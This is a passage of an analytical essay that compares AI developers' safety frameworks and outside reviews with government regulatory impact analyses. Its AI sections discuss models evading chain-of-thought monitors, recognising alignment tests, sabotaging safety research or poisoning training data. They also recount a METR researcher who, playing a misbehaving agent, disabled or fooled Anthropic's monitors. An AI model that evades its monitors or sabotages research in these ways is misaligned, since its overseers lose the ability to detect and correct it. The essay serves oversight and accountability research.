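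Scoring the frameworks makes it easier to notice when a developer weakens a promise. Google DeepMind used to illustrate its threshold for automated AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. In the next version it referred only to "historical rates", which are much harder to test against, and it lost marks. xAI also lost marks, after replacing "would" with "may" in several places. Neither company gave a clear justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors did not, and explained its reasons at length. Its leading score of 34% is for the previous version, from May 2025.

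### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The best-documented dispute over whether a developer's published assessments match its framework concerns OpenAI. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. It also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical thresholds and is the one SaferAI graded. When OpenAI announced the new framework, it described the older one as still "the foundation" of its approach.

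The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each category except manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better than testing before release. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow tests that heavily prompt it to. A Tier 2 model does the work of a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection. With a Tier 3 model, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control.

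In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog on AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the California statute at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had given no tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that developers may choose their own rules but must then follow them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied and that it shares its findings through system cards and its frameworks.

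OpenAI promised less than this dispute suggests. Forlini describes a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each category, but in the framework OpenAI says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also says that it records the results in a separate model report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but it never says that it will publish the tiers. OpenAI may therefore have assigned tiers privately, so it is less clear that it broke the law than that it left readers without the tiers.

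OpenAI publishes ratings under the Preparedness Framework, so how much readers are missing depends on the category. It rated the GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) uses the same categories. The table shows the card's ratings, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, beside the newer framework.

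| Category in the newer framework | Tiers | Rating of GPT-6.2 Astra under the older framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Critical, in words close to Tier 3 |
| CBRN weapons | Three | High for biological and chemical risk, in words close to Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No rating |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | High for AI self-improvement, which is only part of the category |

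The omission matters less for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a patient reader can work out the likely tier, than for loss of control, where a reader can't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 50 pages of relevant evidence on the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it, including a dozen on whether it can evade monitors. OpenAI published both the tiers and these results but didn't say which tier the results pointed to. Its best defence is that the loss-of-control tiers are mostly exploratory, but it could have given a provisional tier with that caveat.

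The question became more pressing with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that in some tests this model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Tier 2 requires, among other things, that a model can evade detection "reliably". Better results in some tests don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this, but they are a good reason to want OpenAI's judgement on whether it can, which the High rating for self-improvement doesn't provide.

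Midas and OpenAI had a similar dispute in February over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), Midas thought the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for the model because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In both disputes, outsiders could not establish from the framework and the system card whether OpenAI had kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues had warned that vague commitments would have this effect.

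Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating and said that the rating required stronger safeguards. This is some evidence that OpenAI was not moving the threshold to suit the model, although the timing of the revision could suggest that it was.

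### Beside the government record

Several of these gaps also appear in RIAs. American agencies usually named benefits and some alternatives, but seldom gave good evidence for the benefits or considered a wide range of options. Developers usually name two to four kinds of risk, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left others out. Developers also name thresholds, but half scored 10% or less for showing that their thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk acceptable. OpenAI's silence on the loss-of-control tier resembles the EPA's failure, in 16 analyses, to subtract costs from benefits after putting dollar values on some of each. Some companies published no framework, just as some New Zealand proposals went to Cabinet without an impact statement.

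The percentages can't be compared. The Mercatus average of 10.7 out of 20 is about 54%, three times the median for AI frameworks, but much of that difference could come from the scoring scales. Mercatus gave 20% (1 point out of 5) for a perfunctory statement and 40% for some relevant discussion, while SaferAI gives 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 25% for a partial treatment.

The standards also differ. Mercatus checked whether agencies had followed instructions that presidents had been giving for decades, while SaferAI checked whether companies had adopted the practices of the nuclear and aviation industries, in documents that most of them were writing for the first time. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

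A fairer test would apply SaferAI's criteria to the government's instructions to agencies. Those instructions might score poorly. Clinton's order requires that benefits "justify" costs but doesn't specify by how much, which is about as vague as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But agencies have to apply the instruction to one rule at a time and publish the result, so researchers can see how they interpreted it. The equivalent for AI would be a scorecard that checked each system card and risk report against the developer's framework.

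### Writing to the checklist

SaferAI has made it easy for developers to improve their scores. It published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, and any developer could reach 54% by copying its rivals' best provisions, without changing how it tests its models. Some marks are very easy to earn. xAI got 50% for the tone set by its leadership, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Promises may also be easier to make for companies with less capable models, because they are less likely to have to keep them. Companies outside the leading five hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

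Even so, a rising score would have some value, because a specific promise gives outsiders something to hold a developer to. Midas could complain about missing tiers only because OpenAI had described them. SB 53 strengthens this effect by making a developer's published promises binding, but it also gives lawyers a reason to add phrases like "where appropriate and practicable", which lower scores on SaferAI's scale. If scores rise anyway because of firm commitments, that would be better evidence of a change in attitude than the same rise in 2025.

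Higher scores on some criteria would matter more than on others. A numerical limit on how often safeguards may fail, or a guarantee that outside evaluators can publish their findings, would constrain a developer when it most wanted to release a model. But a developer can score highly even on a demanding criterion with a weak arrangement. Anthropic scored 75% for regular outside reviews, although it limited them to checking whether it had followed its procedures. A developer could also earn full marks for clear thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model, a problem Stelling and colleagues say their method can't detect.

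OpenAI would probably get credit under SaferAI's criteria for the loss-of-control tiers in its new framework, which are more specific than most developers' thresholds for that risk. Its score could therefore have gone up in May 2026, even though OpenAI did not disclose in the system cards for its next three releases which tier the models had reached.

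## Expert reviews of single assessments

A case study of a single assessment can find faults that a scorecard misses. In 2009, the law professor Wendy Wagner examined the EPA's analysis of the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which limited power plant pollution that drifts across state lines. She found that the long, sophisticated analysis explained the EPA's preferred rule in detail but gave little information about whether an alternative would have been better.

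Some errors are only visible to people who can inspect the computer model behind the figures. In 2018, the EPA and the highway safety agency NHTSA proposed to relax the limits on exhaust from cars. Cecot and Hahn (2020), in *Transparency in Agency Cost–Benefit Analysis*, report that academics and the EPA's own Science Advisory Board examined one of the models behind the proposal and found errors that might have changed whether benefits exceeded costs. Even staff at the EPA, which co-wrote the proposal, had trouble checking the work. According to press reports that Cecot and Hahn cite, the staff asked NHTSA for the model's code but received a compiled program, so they couldn't read all of its calculations.

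### What outsiders can check in government analyses

Cecot and Hahn measured how common this problem is by grading the analyses of significant American rules issued between October 2015 and September 2018. Many analyses did badly at showing readers how the agency had produced them and what part they played in the decision. Most did badly at showing the rule's effects and how the agency had calculated them. Even among analyses that put a dollar value on some costs and benefits, most did not have their data, models and sources readily available online. This fits Ellig's results on openness.

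Cecot and Hahn want agencies to publish their models and inputs, but they think it is too early to require all the raw data from the underlying studies. One of their examples is the Six Cities study, which linked fine particles in the air to early deaths and supports some of the largest benefits in federal regulation. Its researchers used medical records that they had promised to keep confidential, so they have never released the raw data, but independent researchers have verified the results.

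Anthropic has tried something similar with METR, which saw confidential material and reviewed the company's risk assessments five times between October 2025 and November 2026.

### The pilot report of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman et al., 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as poisoning the training data of future models, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The report presented the assessment as practice for possible future obligations. Both models were already in public use, so the assessment could not have changed the decision to release them.

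Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed consistent across conversations. Anthropic then argued that each of nine routes to catastrophe contributed little risk.

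METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, and samples of data from its alignment tests. It also answered a checklist of assumptions METR needed to make, for example that nobody at Anthropic had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. METR wanted to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether theirs would match. It interviewed only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

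METR agreed that the risk was low. It listed three significant disagreements and nine minor ones, but none was serious enough to change that conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant disagreements and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic dealt with many of those by revising its report.

The most important disagreement was about the second claim. Anthropic assumed that a model with a hidden plan would have to work it out in its chain of thought, where monitors could find it. METR thought training could have made some misbehaviour almost instinctive, so the model would never need to write anything incriminating. For a similar reason, it thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4's good behaviour on alignment tests did not depend on recognising them as tests. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research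 or poison training data.

Some of METR's minor points show how closely it read. Anthropic had cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, as evidence that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR answered that this weakness reveals almost nothing about how well a model does complex work. Anthropic might have earned credit on a scorecard for supplying the jailbreak results as evidence.

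The review also corrected a factual error. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public version could not have found this error, because Anthropic itself had been wrong about how it trained the model.

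METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its computing power had grown between models. METR asked Anthropic to specify which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. That would be a good question to ask about any risk assessment, because it would help to expose performative ones.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

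In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a new sabotage report and a broader risk report, both of which covered its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the sabotage report in March and the risk report's section on automated research in May.

Anthropic again argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR read an unredacted version of the report, including five passages that Anthropic had kept from the public. It again agreed with the conclusion, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main worry was still that the model might recognise alignment tests. This time it had some evidence that the tests were missing misbehaviour, because it knew of minor cases that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on March 3, and METR expected the company to publish something close to it.

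METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of heavy use are quite good evidence that a model has no dramatic ability that testers missed, but much weaker evidence about rare or well-hidden sabotage. Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement about the risk doesn't show that the original assessment was good enough to justify the release.

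The May review also accepted the conclusion, but it was more critical of the assessment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this, and said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

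Much of the problem was a survey in which Anthropic asked its staff about their use of the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, for several reasons:

- The sample was too small. If 15 people answer a question and all say no, for example, the true share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 18%, by the usual statistical standard.
- The answer options were too coarse. With only a few options, staff may have to give the same answer about a model that does half of a researcher's job as about one that does almost none of it.
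- METR objected to the way Anthropic framed the survey. Its own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.
- Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no. In a large survey this would hardly matter, but in a small one it could.

The argument also had a gap that a better survey wouldn't have filled. Anthropic focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that a model could greatly speed up AI research before reaching that point, and that this might also be dangerous.

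METR wrote a second version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover the changes that Anthropic planned. It still judged that, even with those changes, the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its next report, in August, Anthropic did estimate how much AI was speeding up its research, though METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

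### The misalignment section of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports but was grateful for this one, because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

The argument about misalignment had changed since the pilot. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. None of the report's eight main claims is that the models are unreliable at long tasks. An outsider can test whether a model fails at hour-long tasks, but it's much harder to test whether a capable model would misbehave if it got the chance. Anthropic lists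 as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which was METR's main complaint in March.

The outside review was brief for such a long argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. After its feedback, Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording but none of their conclusions. The pilot review had included interviews, a checklist and two months of questions. This one covered more capable models and a more elaborate argument, but the reviewers had much less evidence to check that argument against.

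### The doubling threshold

METR had far better access for its review of the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting the threshold in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

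*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the different accounts Anthropic gave the public and METR of how close AI was to doubling the speed of the company's research. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

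The public wording described the central estimate accurately, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty, which was the most important part. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the standard error is 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not to anything a reader would guess from "not yet". An early-warning threshold is supposed to prompt action before anyone is sure, so readers needed to know there was a substantial chance it had been crossed.

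METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because research can go twice as fast for some time before it produces a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

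In the same week, Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra reports. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

### METR's measurement of the speed-up

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a longer study, which METR published on the same day, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

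The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

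| Who made the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public August report | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, private August report | Just below 2, plausibly above it |
| METR, from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR, from test scores up to October | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

Even if its interval were narrower, the last row wouldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR measured against an average rate that includes most of 2025, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. For this purpose, METR's figure is too low if AI was already helping in 2025, and too high if the fastest earlier stretch was well above the average.

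Outsiders can check some of this work because METR published the chart of scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew it under different assumptions. For example, if scores jumped when Anthropic built its first Mythos model, which is more capable than its Opus models, and progress also became faster from then on, the new rate is only about 1.6 times the old one. dprkay still thinks METR is probably right that the rate is now about double, but suspects it was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

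The published scores also show why METR needed inside access. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the released models, one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

The cause of the speed-up is harder to check than its size. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and said it was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that much of the speed-up could come from growth in the computing power researchers use to run experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it.

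Tadepalli uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. If AI multiplies labour by ten and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If the company also buys ten times as much computing power for experiments, progress becomes ten times as fast, but a good part of the increase comes from the extra computing power. After allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

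The dispute matters because one condition of the threshold is that AI is plausibly the cause. Outsiders can't resolve it because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was mostly responsible.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so readers have to take METR's word that it found nothing likely to stop the acceleration.

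In the pilot review, by contrast, Anthropic had redacted only a few technical details from its own report and marked each redaction. METR saw the redacted text and agreed that keeping it secret was reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a description of the most important redacted material. Access probably explains much of the difference, because an evaluator that sees a company's internal research will base more of its conclusions on things the company doesn't want its competitors to know.

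Anthropic's formal power over METR's text has also varied.

| Date | METR's work | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review of the pilot report | Review the text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Changed nothing |
| September 2026 | Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final wording |
| October 2026 | Review of the misalignment section | Veto publication or redact anything | Redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback |
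| November 2026 | Study of research speed | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

The veto is the most worrying of these powers because the public might never learn of a review that Anthropic blocked. Redactions do less damage if the evaluator can disclose them. In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cecot and Hahn recommend something similar for government agencies that rely on confidential models or data.

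A reader of the November study can verify that the published scores rose faster after October 2025 and test how much that result depends on METR's assumptions, but can't verify why the pace changed or whether it will keep rising. METR's conclusions on those two questions have to be taken on trust, though METR took no payment and doesn't sell the models. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points in May and November, which is some evidence that Anthropic hasn't used its control over the text to suppress criticism. But METR needs Anthropic's consent for any future access, which could make it more cautious without anyone noticing.

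Even an expert with full access has to rely on judgement. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published before the study, argued that it was too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" AI risk. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

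These qualifications are easily lost. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR had limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic defends the general approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it prefers to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Since October it has given a METR team access similar to an employee's.

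### The chemical and biological finding for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without any published outside check on one of its most important claims, that the model could not replace the very rare expertise needed to design and use a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic based this claim on its own tests. The threshold is higher than the one for significant help with known weapons, which Anthropic already treats the model as able to give.

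Outside reviewers who had only the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold. They also found weaknesses in Anthropic's case, which depends heavily on a few experts' judgments of the model's strategic advice and ideas. Only three experts gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons. With so few people, one expert with unusually high or low standards could change the overall impression.

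Anthropic also used automated tests. In one, which involved designing RNA sequences, it told human participants to spend no more than two or three hours. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had an allowance of one million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. At the public price of a similar Anthropic model, those tokens cost about $50, while two or three hours of a specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger allowance, so Anthropic may have underestimated what Mythos 5.1 can do. The reviewers could identify this problem from the public documents but couldn't tell how much it affected the result. Anthropic could find out by rerunning the test with more tokens.

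Anthropic did involve outsiders in other parts of the assessment. METR (2026) made a preliminary evaluation of how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. This outside evidence is modest, but there is even less for the chemical and biological finding.

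### Developers without reviews

METR has examined other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. In those two cases it was mainly making its own judgement of the model, while with Anthropic's reports it also checked, claim by claim, whether the developer's published argument held up. For the GPT-5 evaluation, METR used a checklist like the one it later gave Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading.

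The broadest comparison so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors weren't reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

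Outside reviewers can't judge a developer that refuses to let them in, and this biases the evidence. Companies that expect to do well are probably more willing to be reviewed. If so, the assessments that METR has seen are better than average, and its repeated agreement that risk was low is weak evidence about the companies it hasn't reviewed. xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card, was not among the four companies in the pilot study.

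Reviews also make the companies that allow them look worse. Anyone can now read that Anthropic miscounted a survey answer, misjudged how it had trained a model and told the public less than it told METR about the doubling threshold. A company that allows no reviews has no such public record of faults, even if its assessments contain more of them. Government agencies can't avoid scrutiny so easily. Wagner could criticise the EPA's analysis of the Clean Air Interstate Rule without its permission because the EPA had published it.

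## Incentives, testimony and dates: was the decision already made?

An expert review can show whether an assessment's argument is sound, but an analyst can write a sound argument for a decision somebody else made months earlier. For example, METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, but the public was already using both models the report covered. To find out whether an assessment could have changed a decision, we need to know what its author stood to gain, what people who were present say, and the order of events.

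### Why write an assessment that nobody will use?

Governments may demand assessments as a means of political control. A president or legislature can't watch everything an agency does, so it makes the agency put its reasons on record. Ellig summarises two versions of this idea. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that one purpose of the American law on rulemaking is to give controversial rules a long public discussion and a thorough record. Agencies would then take the most care over the rules that people were most likely to attack. The law professor Eric Posner argued in 2001 that presidents use cost-benefit analysis to monitor agencies, so they will demand less of it from agencies they trust.

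The other explanation is that the assessment is symbolic. An organisation produces it because having one makes its decision look legitimate, whether or not anybody uses it. The political scientist Claudio Radaelli counts this among several purposes RIA can serve. The sociologist Lauren Edelman also described how American companies responded to vague civil rights laws by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies that didn't necessarily change how they treated staff. Michael Power, who studies accounting, argued that audits can reassure outsiders while checking little more than the paperwork.

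A simple example shows how both could be right. Suppose an author values a better decision at 100, and the staff time and delay needed for a thorough analysis at 10. The analysis is worthwhile for the author if it has more than a 10% chance of changing the decision. The expected gain is 30 if that chance is 30%, but only 2 if it is 2%.

Once authors must publish an assessment, one who writes nothing loses 20 because the project is held up. An author who writes a thin document loses only 1 and satisfies the requirement, but the document never changes a decision. In the last column, a reviewer rejects half of all thin documents, and the author also loses 20 for each rejection.

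| What the author writes | 30% chance of changing the decision | 2% chance | 2% chance, with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| A thin document | −1 | −1 | −11 |
| A thorough analysis | +20 | −8 | −8 |

When the decision is nearly settled, the author does best by writing a thin, performative assessment. A strict reviewer makes thorough work the better choice, but that work still has almost no chance of changing the decision. Review can therefore improve assessments without making them more influential, unless the reviewer can also act on what they contain. For this reason, good analysis is weak evidence that an assessment influenced the decision.

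In the model, a better decision is a gain to the author, which is a generous assumption. An official who has promised a rule, or an executive who has promised a launch, may lose if the assessment finds that it should wait, and so may prefer not to find out.

### What agency economists say

The best testimony about governments comes from Williams (2008), *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies*. Williams had spent more than 25 years in this kind of work, including as a senior economist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He interviewed senior economists at American health, safety, environmental and homeland security agencies, mostly in confidence.

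Each economist rated from 1 to 10 how much influence economic analysis usually had on their agency's rules, and how much it should have. Ratings of actual influence ranged from 2 to 10. They averaged a little over 5, based on a later Mercatus Center version of the table that corrects an apparent typing error. Ratings of desired influence averaged 8.

Some of the economists described performative assessments. One said the agency made its decisions first and that the point of the RIA was "just to put a nice neat packaging on it". At another agency, a small group decided and everybody else did the paperwork. Most acknowledged some pressure to make the analysis fit a decision, though they called it subtle. One had never seen anybody rewarded for an analysis that suggested less regulation. Another said managers counted the rules they issued and would give no credit for examining ten possible rules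 and finding that eight weren't needed.

Many also complained about time pressure. One described "false deadlines", where staff rushed to finish a proposal that then sat untouched for months or years. In the rush, the economists had skimped on data and on considering alternatives, when both could have made a difference.

Williams's worst experience was with an FDA rule on seafood safety. The official drafting it told him that the rule would probably have no public health benefits, because its main purpose was to stop Congress from moving the seafood programme to the Department of Agriculture. When the costs turned out to be about ten times the benefits, managers pressed him to change the numbers. One Friday, someone told him not to come back to work unless he agreed.

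Williams gave in. The office in charge of the rule dictated lower cost estimates, and he managed to keep his own figures only as an upper bound. For the benefits, senior managers had two scientists estimate that the rule would prevent half of all illnesses caused by seafood. One was about to retire, and the other came from a different agency and didn't know the details of the rule. Staff at OMB objected, but the White House told them to back off. According to Williams, the predicted fall in illness never happened.

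The published RIA included a range of costs and an expert estimate of benefits, so a reviewer using a checklist would probably have given the FDA credit for both. Where the numbers came from became known only because an insider revealed it.

Williams's sample was small and not random, and he points out that any analyst is likely to want more influence. His seafood story is one person's account, though it is more believable because he admits to compromising his own work.

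Other officials gave a much more favourable account. Williams reproduces a table, credited to a 1998 report by Congress's auditor, on how agencies had used 20 economic analyses. Officials said ten had identified the most cost-effective approach, and seven had helped with matters such as whom a rule should cover or when it should start. Only two had served to defend or document a decision, and one had played no role.

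Officials have some reason to say that their analyses were useful, but the claim can be true even if the agency decided very early to regulate, because it can still use analysis to decide how. The RIA then justifies the decision to regulate after the fact, but it also contributes to the rule's design. Ellig reports that studies of economic analysis most often find that it influences the details of a rule.

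In a few agencies, a specific law requires officials to consider economic effects. Economists there told Williams they had about as much influence as they wanted. This fits the model, because their analysis had a fair chance of changing the decision.

### What agencies say about their own decisions

The Mercatus scorers graded both the quality of agencies' analysis and how well agencies explained their use of it. Agencies gave a reasonably thorough explanation for only 29 of the 130 rules. For 77 rules (59%), Ellig writes, they did not explain how any part of the analysis had affected a decision.

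"No explanation" is probably too strong. These 77 rules scored 0 or 1 according to Ellig's text, but 0 to 2 according to his chart, and a 2 means some relevant discussion. The chart is almost certainly right, because if all 77 had scored 0 or 1, the average for the 130 rules could have reached the reported 2.3 only if nearly every rule had the highest score its group allowed. It is safer to say that agencies explained little or nothing for 59% of rules.

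In his Senate testimony, *Comprehensive Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015), Ellig said that RIAs had often seemed to be advocacy for decisions already made. He conceded that agencies might be using analysis more often than they recorded. In a later paper he quotes Sally Katzen, a former head of OIRA, as writing that too often "agencies conduct analyses after decisions have been made". But the page number he gives falls outside her article, so the words may be somebody else's.

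Agencies may also keep quiet for an innocent reason, which is that they want to avoid lawsuits. If an agency says it relied on an analysis, opponents can challenge that analysis in court. Two kinds of rule suggest that the law does affect what agencies are willing to say:

- The Clean Air Act forbids the EPA from considering costs when it sets national air quality standards. The EPA's analyses of these standards scored well for quality, averaging 13.5 out of 20 against 10.5 for other rules. But after allowing for other factors, the EPA explained its use of them less well than agencies usually did.
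- Another law requires the Department of Energy to weigh seven factors, including savings and economic impact, when it sets efficiency standards for appliances and equipment. The department explained its use of these analyses much better than agencies usually did.

The EPA may also have said little about using its cost-benefit analyses of air quality standards because it wasn't using them. Williams quotes a 1984 report in which Congress's auditor found that the EPA was preparing these expensive analyses and then not using them, because of the legal restriction. Congress had made the analyses performative by ruling out any consideration of costs in advance, while a presidential order still required the EPA to estimate costs.

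A political pattern in the scores is harder to attribute to fear of the courts. Ellig grouped agencies by how conservative or liberal experts rated them. The table gives their average scores, out of 5, for explaining how they used analysis.

| Agencies | Under George W. Bush | Under Obama |
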